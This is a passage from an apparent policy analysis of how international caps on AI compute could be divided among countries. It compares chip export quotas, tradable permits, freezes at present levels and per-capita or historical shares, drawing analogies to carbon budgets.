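The United States has already set chip quotas for most countries without a treaty. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, the rule was intended to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep most countries at least a generation behind the leading models.

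The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could buy none. All the rest, from India and Switzerland to Yemen, were in the middle tier, and each could import a total of 49,901 H100-equivalents, worth about $1.25 billion, until the end of 2027.

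Every middle-tier country had this same quota, whatever its population, so India could import one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people and Singapore one for every 120. The table's last column divides the four countries' combined quota in proportion to population.

| Country | Population (millions) | Quota | Quota per million people | Quota if divided by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 | 49,901 | 34 | 163,000 |
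| Indonesia | 285 | 49,901 | 175 | 31,800 |
| Malaysia | 36 | 49,901 | 1,390 | 4,000 |
| Singapore | 6 | 49,901 | 8,320 | 700 |

A per-person rule would have more than tripled India's quota at the expense of the other three. It would have been especially bad for Malaysia, which CSIS considers the country with the most to lose from the framework. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Nearly half of that was designed for advanced AI chips, enough for over 1.5 million H100s at roughly one kilowatt each. Foreign companies, including TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, planned to use much of this capacity. Malaysia could therefore make a strong case based on trade and planned investment, but not on population.

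The quota was less strict than it looked. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025), India could double it by signing an agreement with the American government, and chips shipped before 2025 did not count. Buyers could also import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents outside the quota without a licence. A company from a middle-tier country could acquire up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027 if the company met strict security conditions. American companies could get approval to build data centres in these countries, but each could put no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one of them. That limit, too, was the same for India as for Singapore. The exceptions depended on security and relations with Washington, so a large population did not entitle a country to any of them.

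CSIS adds that the quota would cover fewer chips as they improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The total computing power would stay the same, so the quota would shrink only relative to what other countries had. By January 2026 it equaled about a third of 1 percent of the world's AI compute. A government that wants to keep up with the leaders would need a percentage of a growing total, not a fixed amount of computing power.

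Critics did object that the quotas ignored population. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended basing the caps on each country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States, as part of its proposals for technology cooperation between the United States and India. This comes close to a per-person claim, but it came from a think tank, and population was only one of three criteria. Friendliness is not a measure of fairness, and China could hardly have accepted it in a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment also quoted a chip company executive who expected India to exceed its cap soon, because demand for newer chips was growing and about 17,000 of them would use up the quota.

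Other objections were about scale and status. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) points out that a single new data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 chips, twice a country's three-year quota. CSIS answers the defence that most of these countries were never going to lead in AI by arguing that telling a country it would not have won anyway is very different from saying "you are not allowed to try". Small and large countries alike can make this argument, because it rests on the equality of states rather than of people.

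The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, but it did not propose a fairer way to divide the chips.

The episode also shows that a country seeking compute can be in a much weaker position than one seeking emission rights. A country that rejects its emission allowance can keep burning its own coal, but few countries can make advanced AI chips, so one that rejects its chip quota may have to go without unless another supplier steps in.

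### Permits that companies can trade

A regulator can limit the world's total compute without giving each country a quota. In February 2026, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a cap on the total compute used for high-risk training runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run, and the number would depend on the run's risk as well as its size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP might need permits for half that amount if independent evaluators judged the developer's safeguards strong, and for double if they judged them weak. Developers could trade the permits, so compute would go to whoever was willing to pay most.

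Poor countries would probably buy few permits at auction, but they could claim part of the revenue. Suppose an auction raised $11 billion, and countries A and B from the first section, with 50 million and 500 million people, shared it by population. B would receive $10 billion even if its companies bought no permits. Christoph suggests spending the revenue instead on auditing, facilities for testing AI systems and safety research in countries that lack them. This would distribute the money by need rather than population. It would also correct a bias in the scheme against developers in countries without recognised evaluators, who might otherwise struggle to prove that their safeguards were good and have to buy more permits.

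Christoph warns against taking the comparison with carbon too far, because compute is not itself harmful. Developers might also split a large run into small ones that don't need permits.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give allowances to companies for free, because they fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without the scheme. Their allowances would cover only inference for customers, as they think a cap on all AI development would harm research. They describe two formulas that existing carbon markets use:

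Grandfathering: *A*ᵢ = γ × *H*ᵢ

Benchmarking: *A*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ × *B* × *C*ᵢ

*A*ᵢ is the allowance of company *i*, and *H*ᵢ is its past use. The factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces the allowance over time. In the second formula, *O*ᵢ is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure in FLOP, and *B* is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per operation. *C*ᵢ is normally 1, but the regulator can change it to reward or penalise a company.

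Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking because it rewards efficiency. Suppose company X performs 100 units of computation and company Y performs 10, and the benchmark gives them one allowance, covering one unit of power, per unit of computation. X receives 100 allowances but needs 125 because its equipment is inefficient. Y receives 10 and needs only 8, so it can sell two. X still receives ten times as many allowances as Y because it already does ten times as much computation, and a country with no AI companies would receive none. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European carbon market's two-year average as a way to measure output, which would make allocations depend on past use again.

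Benchmarking also sets no limit on the total, since allowances increase with output. China's Copenhagen target set no limit on total emissions for the same reason. A true world cap would need a further step that scales everyone's allowances down to fit it.

Giving every company the same allowance would be unfair in their view, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and a start-up like Harvey AI, their example, has far fewer. If allowances should depend on how many people a service reaches, the government of a populous country could seek a larger one by asking why the formula counts only people who already use AI and not those who would if they could afford it.

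Their model also indicates what a fairer allocation would change. A company chooses how many operations *x* to perform and how many allowances *y* to sell, with a negative *y* meaning that it buys. Its allowance covers *F* operations, each operation costs *a*, and the market price of an allowance for one operation is *b*. The benefit of more computation is −*x*⁻ᵏ, which rises with *x* but ever more slowly, at a rate that depends on *k*. The company maximises

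−*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax* + *by*, where *x* + *y* ≤ *F*

and the best choice is

*x*\* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)) and *y*\* = *F* − *x*\*

The allowance *F* does not appear in the formula for *x*\*. With *k* and *a* both equal to 1 and a price of 3, the company performs half a unit of computation whether its allowance is 0.2 or 2. In the first case it buys 0.3, and in the second it sells 1.5. If countries behaved the same way, a larger allowance for a poor country would bring it money but no additional compute, just as country B sold its spare emission rights to A under equal cumulative shares. The result assumes everyone trades at the market price. Governments that see compute as a matter of national security might refuse to sell, or forbid their companies to buy from a rival, and then the initial allocation would determine how much each country could compute.

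*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, combines national caps with permits. Under its "Plan A", the United States, China and other countries limit their production of robots and compute to a fourfold increase each year. Companies buy permits from the state within these caps and can trade them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital that funds a basic income, because the public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend" while a small group still owns the machines.

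In the scenario, the dividend is $45,000 per person in 2032. Paying that to about 350 million Americans would cost nearly $16 trillion. Shared equally among everyone in the world, the same money would come to less than $1,900 each. Poorer countries could use the argument for a dividend at home to ask for one abroad, but a government that had just promised its voters $45,000 would be unlikely to agree.

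Countries would still have to negotiate the national caps. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, expects the caps on robots to be the hardest part of the deal, with no obvious compromise between the United States and China. China leads in robots, so the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has, and a per-person limit would reduce China's lead. The positions would be reversed for chips, because the United States has more of them and China has four times as many people. Each government would want one rule for robots and the opposite rule for chips. This would make it hard to present either rule as a matter of principle, but it might allow the two governments to make a trade.

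In the scenario, a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", decides which training methods are unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this only gives the powerful a well-informed way to use force. If governments set compute caps by the same vote, countries with little AI would have the least influence, even though they have the best equity claims.

### A freeze at present levels

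A treaty that let each country keep the chips it has but add no more would be a form of grandfathering. It would favour the United States, which controlled about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). A country with the same limit on training runs as the United States could still have almost no chips to train with.

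Uniform growth limits have the same effect on shares. If Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year applied separately to each country, a country that made 100,000 chips in the first year could make 6.4 million three years later, and one that made 1,000 could make 64,000. The ratio would still be 100 to 1, but the gap would have grown from 99,000 chips to over 6.3 million. A government could present this as equal treatment, much as industrialised countries did with equal percentage cuts in emissions.

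The choice of date would matter far more than it does for emissions, because the stock of chips grows so quickly. If governments announced the date in advance, those with money would hurry to buy chips before it. If they chose a past date, countries that had just begun to build would lose most of their existing or planned chips.

Chips also wear out within a few years, so the treaty would need a rule for replacements. If it counted chips rather than H100-equivalents, a country could replace each H100 with a GB300 and nearly quadruple its computing power. If it counted computing power, every country could keep what it had, but the largest owners would be entitled to most of the new chips. The production limit in the MIRI draft could work this way, since its first purpose is to allow old chips to be replaced. Latecomers would then have to compete for the "modest expansion".

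Before any freeze, governments would have to find out who holds the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents from satellite images, but smaller ones are much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A government would have a reason to overreport its chips under a freeze, to get a higher limit, and to hide some under equal shares per person if it had more than its share.

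The table compares the designs, with the two kinds of permit listed separately because they distribute different things.

| Design | What governments would divide | Who gains by default | Equity claim that countries could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ceiling on every training run | Nothing, unless approvals or chip production are limited too | Owners of existing models and large stocks of chips | Access to models, chips and chip-making equipment |
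| Flat chip quota for each country | A fixed number of chips per country | Small countries, and countries exempt from the quota | A quota in proportion to population |
| Permits sold at auction | Revenue from the sale | Companies that can pay most, and whoever receives the revenue | Revenue shared by population or need |
| Free permits by efficiency benchmark | Permits among companies | Large, efficient AI companies and their home countries | Permits for people who do not yet use AI |
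| Freeze at present levels | Existing capacity, and the right to replace it | The United States | Equal shares per person, or larger shares for latecomers |

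## Claims based on compute per person

Dividing a compute cap by population would give almost every country a share of the world's AI chips very different from its current one. Customs records provide an estimate of current shares, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

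A Taiwanese journalist, 何 (2026), reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that, according to the same analysis, the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips if each chip counts equally. China's share of compute is lower than its share of chips because many of its chips are weak. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and sales figures to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation. Together these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, while the same number of Nvidia's B200 chips would have the power of about 280,000.

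### The sum

The United States has about 0.34 billion people and China 1.41 billion. Dividing each country's percentage of compute by its population gives the ratio between them:

(72 / 0.34) ÷ (10 / 1.41) ≈ 212 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 30

On average, then, an American has about 30 times as much AI compute as a Chinese person. The table applies the same shares to the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. The last column converts the result into how long each person could use an H100 if everyone in the country took turns.

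| | Population (billions) | Share of AI compute | H100-equivalents per million people | H100 time per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.34 | 72% | 31,800 | 46 minutes |
| China | 1.41 | 10% | 1,060 | 1.5 minutes |
| Rest of the world | 6.55 | 18% | 410 | 36 seconds |
| World | 8.3 | 100% | 1,810 | 2.6 minutes |

China has less compute per person than the world average, but more than twice as much as the rest of the world outside the United States, even though that group includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

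Other estimates give similar results. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts total American compute at roughly seven times China's, or 29 times per person. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times, or 37 times per person. Epoch AI's earlier count of large groups of linked chips in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15 percent, a per-person ratio of 21. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures of this kind for China are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify. China could make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing a different unit. If every chip counted equally, the per-person ratio would be below 19 even if Americans had every chip outside China.

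Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. If a count missed all of these, correcting it would raise China's total by about half, and a ratio of 30 would fall to 20. Customs records include only some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

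For poorer countries, the available figures mostly cover computing in general. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, counts secure internet servers, the machines behind encrypted websites. The United States has 200 times as many per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These servers are a poor proxy for AI chips, since China has only 1 percent of the servers but about 10 percent of AI compute. But the World Bank's other measures also show very little computing in the poorest countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has 16 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, and none of the 500 most powerful supercomputers.

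### An equal split

Equal per-capita allocation would divide those 15 million H100-equivalents as follows.

| | Present share | Equal share | Equal share in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 0.6 million |
| China | 10% | 17% | 2.5 million |
| India | Part of the remaining 18% | 18% | 2.6 million |
| Africa | Part of the remaining 18% | 19% | 2.9 million |
| Everyone else | Part of the remaining 18% | 42% | 6.3 million |

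Under an equal split per person, China's share of compute would grow by 7 percentage points, to about 1.7 times its present size. India and Africa would gain much more. They hold only part of the 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China, but even if they held all of it, an equal split would double their combined share to 37 percent. India's present share is probably a few percent at most. The World Bank estimates that lower-middle-income countries, including India, together account for 5 percent of rented data-centre capacity.

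China could therefore use the argument, but it would be a weaker advocate for it than India or an African country. Its claim would also expire once it reached the world average, as its claim based on emissions per person did in the mid-2000s. China is unlikely to reach the average for compute soon with Chinese chips alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

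The United States would have to give up 94 percent of its allowance. No American government would accept that overnight, but if the cap allowed the world total to grow, the United States could reach an equal share without switching anything off. Its 10.8 million H100-equivalents would be 4 percent of a world total of about 260 million. The total would reach that level in a little over three years if it grew 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for new capacity, and if all the additional chips went to other countries. This resembles the climate proposal known as contraction and convergence, except that the world total would grow instead of shrinking. If the cap held the total at its present level, the United States could reach an equal share only by giving up computing capacity it already has.

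Countries would also have to buy the chips their allowances permit. The American quotas of 2025 imply a value of about $25,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, filling India's equal share from nothing would cost about $65 billion and Africa's more than $70 billion, before the cost of buildings and electricity. India could probably find the money. Reliance Industries plans to build a single data centre in Gujarat that Epoch AI roughly estimates at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, two-fifths of the country's equal share. Many African countries could not find the money, and the World Bank lists unreliable electricity, scarce technical skills and weak local demand among the other obstacles. These countries would gain from an equal split mainly by selling or leasing their allowances, so their claim would be mostly a claim to money, as it was under the Chinese carbon budgets.

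### Location, owner and user

All of these results depend on which country each chip is assigned to. The customs figures assign it to the country where it ends up. Assigning chips by owner gives a similar result for the United States, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

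The choice matters far more for small countries that host data centres for foreigners. CSIS described Malaysia as on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Its planned capacity for AI chips, enough for 1.5 million H100s, would be about 42,000 per million people, more than the United States had in January 2026. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that a campus planned for Abu Dhabi by 2030 could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, nearly two for each of the United Arab Emirates' 11 million residents. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with American companies.

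If January's stock of chips were split equally per person and chips were counted by location, Malaysia could host about 65,000 H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates about 20,000. Both countries would have to buy a huge number of allowances or abandon their plans, even though most of the people using the chips would live elsewhere. Counting chips by user would assign most of this capacity to the customers' countries.

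China's position also depends on whether the count includes chips that its companies rent abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. When Tan wrote in May 2026, American law permitted all of this, and would have permitted it even in data centres in the United States.

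The INF Tech and Tencent chips come to about 43,000 H100-equivalents. China has about a million fewer H100-equivalents than its equal share of the January total, so adding these two deals would close only 4 percent of the gap. The full total for such deals is larger, because it would include whatever Alibaba and ByteDance use. It will probably keep growing, since Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new Southeast Asian capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

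China would therefore prefer to count compute by location, and the United States would have reason to insist on counting it by user. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026, already leans towards counting by user because it treats remote access to chips as an export. In the climate talks, Chinese researchers took the opposite position on past emissions, which they thought importing countries should in theory pay for. Under the same principle, the compute China rents in Malaysia would count as China's.

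Counting compute by user poses less of a risk to India and Africa. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 percent of the world's exports of cloud computing, which is computing power rented over the internet. In 2023 high-income countries bought 84 percent of the American exports, lower-middle-income countries bought 2 percent, and low-income countries bought almost none. Counting by user would therefore attribute some American compute to Europe, but very little to India or Africa. These trade figures leave out people who use free chatbots, so they somewhat understate use in poor countries.

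A count by location also hides differences in what the chips can do. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveys where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips. It sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suitable for training models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with no public AI cloud. A country in the desert has a count of zero by location, although people there can use models that run elsewhere.

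Counting compute by use is the fairest basis for a per-person claim, because a chip benefits the people who use it. It is also the hardest to verify. Inspectors can visit a data centre, and the host country's government has authority over it. The dataset released with *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) records the nationality of each data centre's operator, which would help with a count by owner. Users are easier to hide because, as Tan notes, a company can rent through anonymous shell companies, disguise its internet address and spread one training run over several data centres. Tan also notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

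A treaty could count chips where they stand but require the host country to obtain allowances from its customers' governments. Small states already have a partial legal model for this. Estonia owns backup servers in Luxembourg, and the two governments agreed to give the site the rights of an embassy. Such an arrangement would work for a hall of chips that one foreign company has reserved for years. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot whose users live in a hundred countries and share the same chips from one second to the next.

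### Who owns a permission

Singer's argument for equal shares of the atmosphere does not carry over directly to chips. People make and buy chips, so a company has a much better claim to its chips than any country has to the air. A chip in Texas doesn't use up anything that belongs to a farmer in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, because factories can make another. Without a cap, unequal compute is like unequal numbers of tractors. It may be a good reason for aid, but it doesn't mean that some people have taken more than their share of a common resource.

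A cap changes this by making permission to run chips scarce. Once governments fix the total, each H100-equivalent that one country may run is one that the others may not. Nobody made this permission or owned it before the cap existed. Similarly, the owner of a coal power station owns the boiler and the chimney but not a right to emit. Private ownership of chips therefore doesn't settle who should be allowed to run them, and equal shares are as reasonable a starting point here as Singer thought they were for the atmosphere.

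The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon was limited before any government noticed, whereas a limit on compute exists only because governments agree to it. Those governments could argue that they created the permissions and may divide them as they please. A government allotted very little compute could answer that a danger to everyone justifies the cap. If a model trained in Texas could cause a disaster in Bihar, people in Bihar bear part of the risk and never agreed to it. On this view, the shared resource is the world's limited tolerance for risk, and whoever trains a dangerous model uses some of it up.

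This answer is persuasive, but it supports giving people in Bihar a say in how high the cap should be, and perhaps compensation for the risk, rather than an equal number of chips. It also implies that allowances should depend on danger, which compute per person doesn't measure. A chip used to read X-rays uses up hardly any of the world's tolerance for risk, while one used to help train the most powerful model yet may use up a lot.

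Current owners also have a claim, because they bought their chips when no limit existed. Under a fixed cap, an immediate equal split would idle about 10 million American H100-equivalents, worth some $250 billion at the price above. That is a good argument for compensation or a gradual transition, but not for permanent grandfathering, because chips wear out within a few years and owning a worn-out chip does not give anyone a right to run its replacement. The per-person claim is strongest for replacements and new capacity, on which no one has yet spent money.

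Compute also has no equivalent of survival emissions, because hardly anyone's survival depends on AI chips yet. A claim to equal compute therefore has to rest on fairness and future opportunity. CSIS objected to the assumption that countries under the American quotas needed less compute than the leading countries. That objection will become stronger if people come to rely on AI for medical advice or schooling.

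### Training and use

Even if permission to use compute belongs to everyone, dividing it by population could waste much of it, because one model can serve the whole world. If 60 countries each trained a similar model, they would use 60 times as much compute as training one model, for much the same result.

Many countries' shares would be large enough for a very large training run. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the largest at the start of 2026, would take 32,000 H100s about a year. If January's stock were split equally, that many chips would be the allowance of 18 million people. More than 60 countries have larger populations, and each could complete such a run within a year if it could afford the chips and used them for nothing else. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, would need about 13 years. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI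 data centre in the world, could do it in ten days. It has about 14 times the capacity of the Huawei site that Cottier and Bye examined.

If a treaty is meant to prevent dangerous training, it is worse for 60 countries to be able to train the most powerful models than for three or four. This is a stronger reason than the waste not to split training compute by population, and it applies even if every country has an equal moral claim.

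A country without training compute could instead ask for access to the finished models. Access alone would leave it dependent on whoever trained them, who could raise the price or withdraw the service. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that states with AI compute on their territory are probably better able to impose their rules on AI systems. A populous country could reasonably ask for a vote on how a shared model is trained and who may use it, which would address these concerns better than a small stock of its own chips.

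Compute for running models is easier to divide by population than compute for training them, because under a cap the chips that serve one person are unavailable to another. A person could use an equal share of the January total, which is 2.6 minutes of H100 time a day. Compute for running models also resembles Singer's sink much more closely than a training run does.

Unequal shares of compute also affect the use of AI more than AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. But a country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers.

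Parrack considers a policy of "pacing", which could cap the compute that developers use for research while they continue to offer their models to customers. Suppose China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same absolute amount. With nine times China's total, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for running models, or 70 times as much per person. Equalizing research compute would therefore nearly double the gap in compute for running models.

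Yet under such a policy, use would have no limit, so permission for it would not be scarce. Countries that wanted more compute for use could not appeal to a common stock of permissions and would again have to ask for help buying chips. The argument from permission applies to whatever a treaty caps, and most proposals cap training, where equal shares make the least sense. Both arguments support a per-person claim only if the cap also covers compute for use. Examples of such caps are a limit on all installed chips and Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for serving customers.

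Even then, negotiators would have to keep the two uses apart. Many chips can both train and run models, so a country with a large allowance for serving its people could also use it for training. India's 2.6 million H100-equivalents, granted so that Indians could use AI, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than five days. The United States and China would probably agree to such an allowance only if inspectors could confirm how the chips were being used.

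## Claims based on accumulated compute and investment

Claims of historical responsibility for warming depend on carbon dioxide accumulating in the air. A government making a similar claim about compute would have to name something that accumulates as countries use compute, and a harm to other countries that grows as it accumulates.

### What builds up, and whom it harms

Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted, as the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) shows, so scientists can express a country's contribution in degrees. By 2024, the United States had contributed about 0.3°C and China about 0.2°C, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on greenhouse gas emissions and their climate impacts*.

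For AI, the closest match to a country's past emissions is the number of operations it has performed. But an operation's only lasting effect is its contribution to a model, and older operations contributed less. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, an operation performed three years ago contributed about a twenty-seventh as much to a model's ability as one performed today. A formula for compute would therefore have to give older operations less weight, whereas Brazil's equations gave older emissions extra weight.

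Installed chips and invested money also accumulate, and both have better records. Know-how is most like carbon dioxide, because it lasts a long time and spreads across borders. But its spread helps other countries catch up, and nobody has a good way to measure know-how.

A counterpart to temperature is even harder to find. One candidate is what a country's models can do, but this capability is not a harm in itself and depends only loosely on spending. The Next Web (2026) compared the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers. In March 2026 the American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464, although private investors had put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025. Under the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the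 time.

Market power is a more plausible harm. A country whose companies own most of the world's AI compute can overcharge foreign customers or cut them off. This power comes from the country's present share and shrinks as soon as competitors build enough capacity, whereas past emissions would keep the planet warm even if the United States stopped emitting tomorrow.

The risk of an AI disaster is morally closest to pollution, because it could hurt people who had no part in creating it. But accumulated compute is a poor measure of this risk, which comes from the models that exist now and what people do with them. An old model poses no danger once every copy is gone, however much compute its training took. Much of the world's compute also has little to do with the most powerful models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with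 the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

A developer with much less compute can also add to the risk. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

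A claim based on the models that owners keep would avoid some of these problems. The large models that companies could keep under the MIRI draft would be a lasting product of past compute. Other countries would still bear any risk from them, so they could reasonably ask for access to them, or a say in how their owners use them, without adding up anyone's past compute.

### A very young stock

Even if a government could show that accumulated compute did harm, most of that compute would be recent. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence range 2.7 to 4.1). Under steady growth, half of the stock is always younger than the doubling time. The table compares that growth rate, and the newer estimate of 2.5 since 2024, with the rate for carbon dioxide.

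| | Compute, growing 3.3 times a year | Compute, growing 2.5 times a year | Carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one year old | 70% | 60% | 2% |
| Less than two years old | 91% | 84% | 3% |
| Age that divides the total in half | 7 months | 9 months | More than 35 years |

The carbon column relies partly on *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026), which puts total emissions up to the end of 2025 at 2,651 billion tonnes, only 44 billion more than a year earlier.

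Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales add up to 18.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies sold 62 percent of that total in 2025, even though the figures for the last quarter were incomplete, and 29 percent in 2024. Moving the start date from 2022 to 2024 would therefore remove only 9 percent of the total, whereas moving the start date for carbon dioxide from 1850 to 1990 removes about half.

A latecomer could also lose its historical claim quickly. Suppose the leader has 72 units of compute and the follower has 10, about the present ratio between the United States and China, and the leader's stock multiplies by 2.5 each year. If the follower matches the leader's additions, it will have 118 units to the leader's 180 after one year and 388 to 450 after two, raising its total from 14 percent of the leader's to 86 percent. A country whose cumulative carbon dioxide emissions were 14 percent of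 the American total would need more than 500 years to reach 86 percent if it matched America's current annual emissions.

Shares of past emissions have moved slowly. According to Evans and Viisainen, the Annex I countries' share of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions fell from 61 percent in 1992 to 52 percent in 2024. With compute growing 2.5 times a year, a group of countries' share of it could fall from 61 to 52 percent in one year if the group bought 46 percent of the new chips.

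China has not added as much compute as the United States, so it can still make a claim based on accumulated compute. However, historical totals understate the current gap because the American share of new compute has risen. A government that wanted to emphasise inequality would do better to cite this year's purchases. For emissions, China has the opposite incentive, to cite historical totals rather than current figures.

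### Wear and obsolescence

Chips don't last nearly as long as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. About 9 percent of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, fail each year, according to the data scientist David Bader in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). At that rate, about half would have failed after seven years.

Most chips lose their value before they break. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, so a three-year-old chip has about a quarter of the performance of a new one. Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for another five years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at only one to three years, although companies spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. Investors disagree about how quickly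 chips lose value, and Fortune (2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro considers fears of rapid depreciation overstated.

None of this affects the totals much as long as the stock is growing fast, because few chips are old. Allowing for a 9 percent annual failure rate raises the share of the stock that is less than a year old from 60 to 64 percent.

But a cap could keep old chips in use longer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip becomes uneconomical when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market will pay for its output. If a cap made computing scarce, that price would rise and owners would keep old chips running. A shortage has already raised prices somewhat. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that chip rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year. Under a strict cap, a head start in chips might last until the chips broke, perhaps a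 decade, instead of the two or three years it lasts when better chips keep arriving.

### An equal share with the past included

A cap would also stop the growth that makes past compute so small compared with new compute. The Chinese researchers' formula, equal cumulative per-capita allocation, gives a way to calculate how much past compute would then count.

Let *K* be the world's computing capacity on the day a cap takes effect, and suppose that capacity had grown by a factor *g* each year until then. If chips had always run at the same fraction of their full speed, the total computation up to that day would be

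∫ *K* *g*ᵗ d*t* = *K* / ln *g*

where *t* is time in years and runs from the distant past up to 0, the day of the cap. With *g* at 2.5, the result is 1.09*K*. In other words, the chips that exist on that day could repeat all the AI computation ever done in about 13 months.

Suppose the cap then holds capacity at *K* for ten years. Past and future computation together come to 11.09*K*. The United States has 4.1 percent of the world's people, so an equal per-capita division entitles it to 0.45*K*. If its share of past computation matched its 72 percent share of chips, it has already used 0.79*K*, more than its entire entitlement, before the ten years begin.

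| Average share of world capacity over ten years | Equal shares, ignoring the past | Equal shares, including the past |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.1% | −3.3% |
| China | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| India | 17.6% | At most 19.5% |

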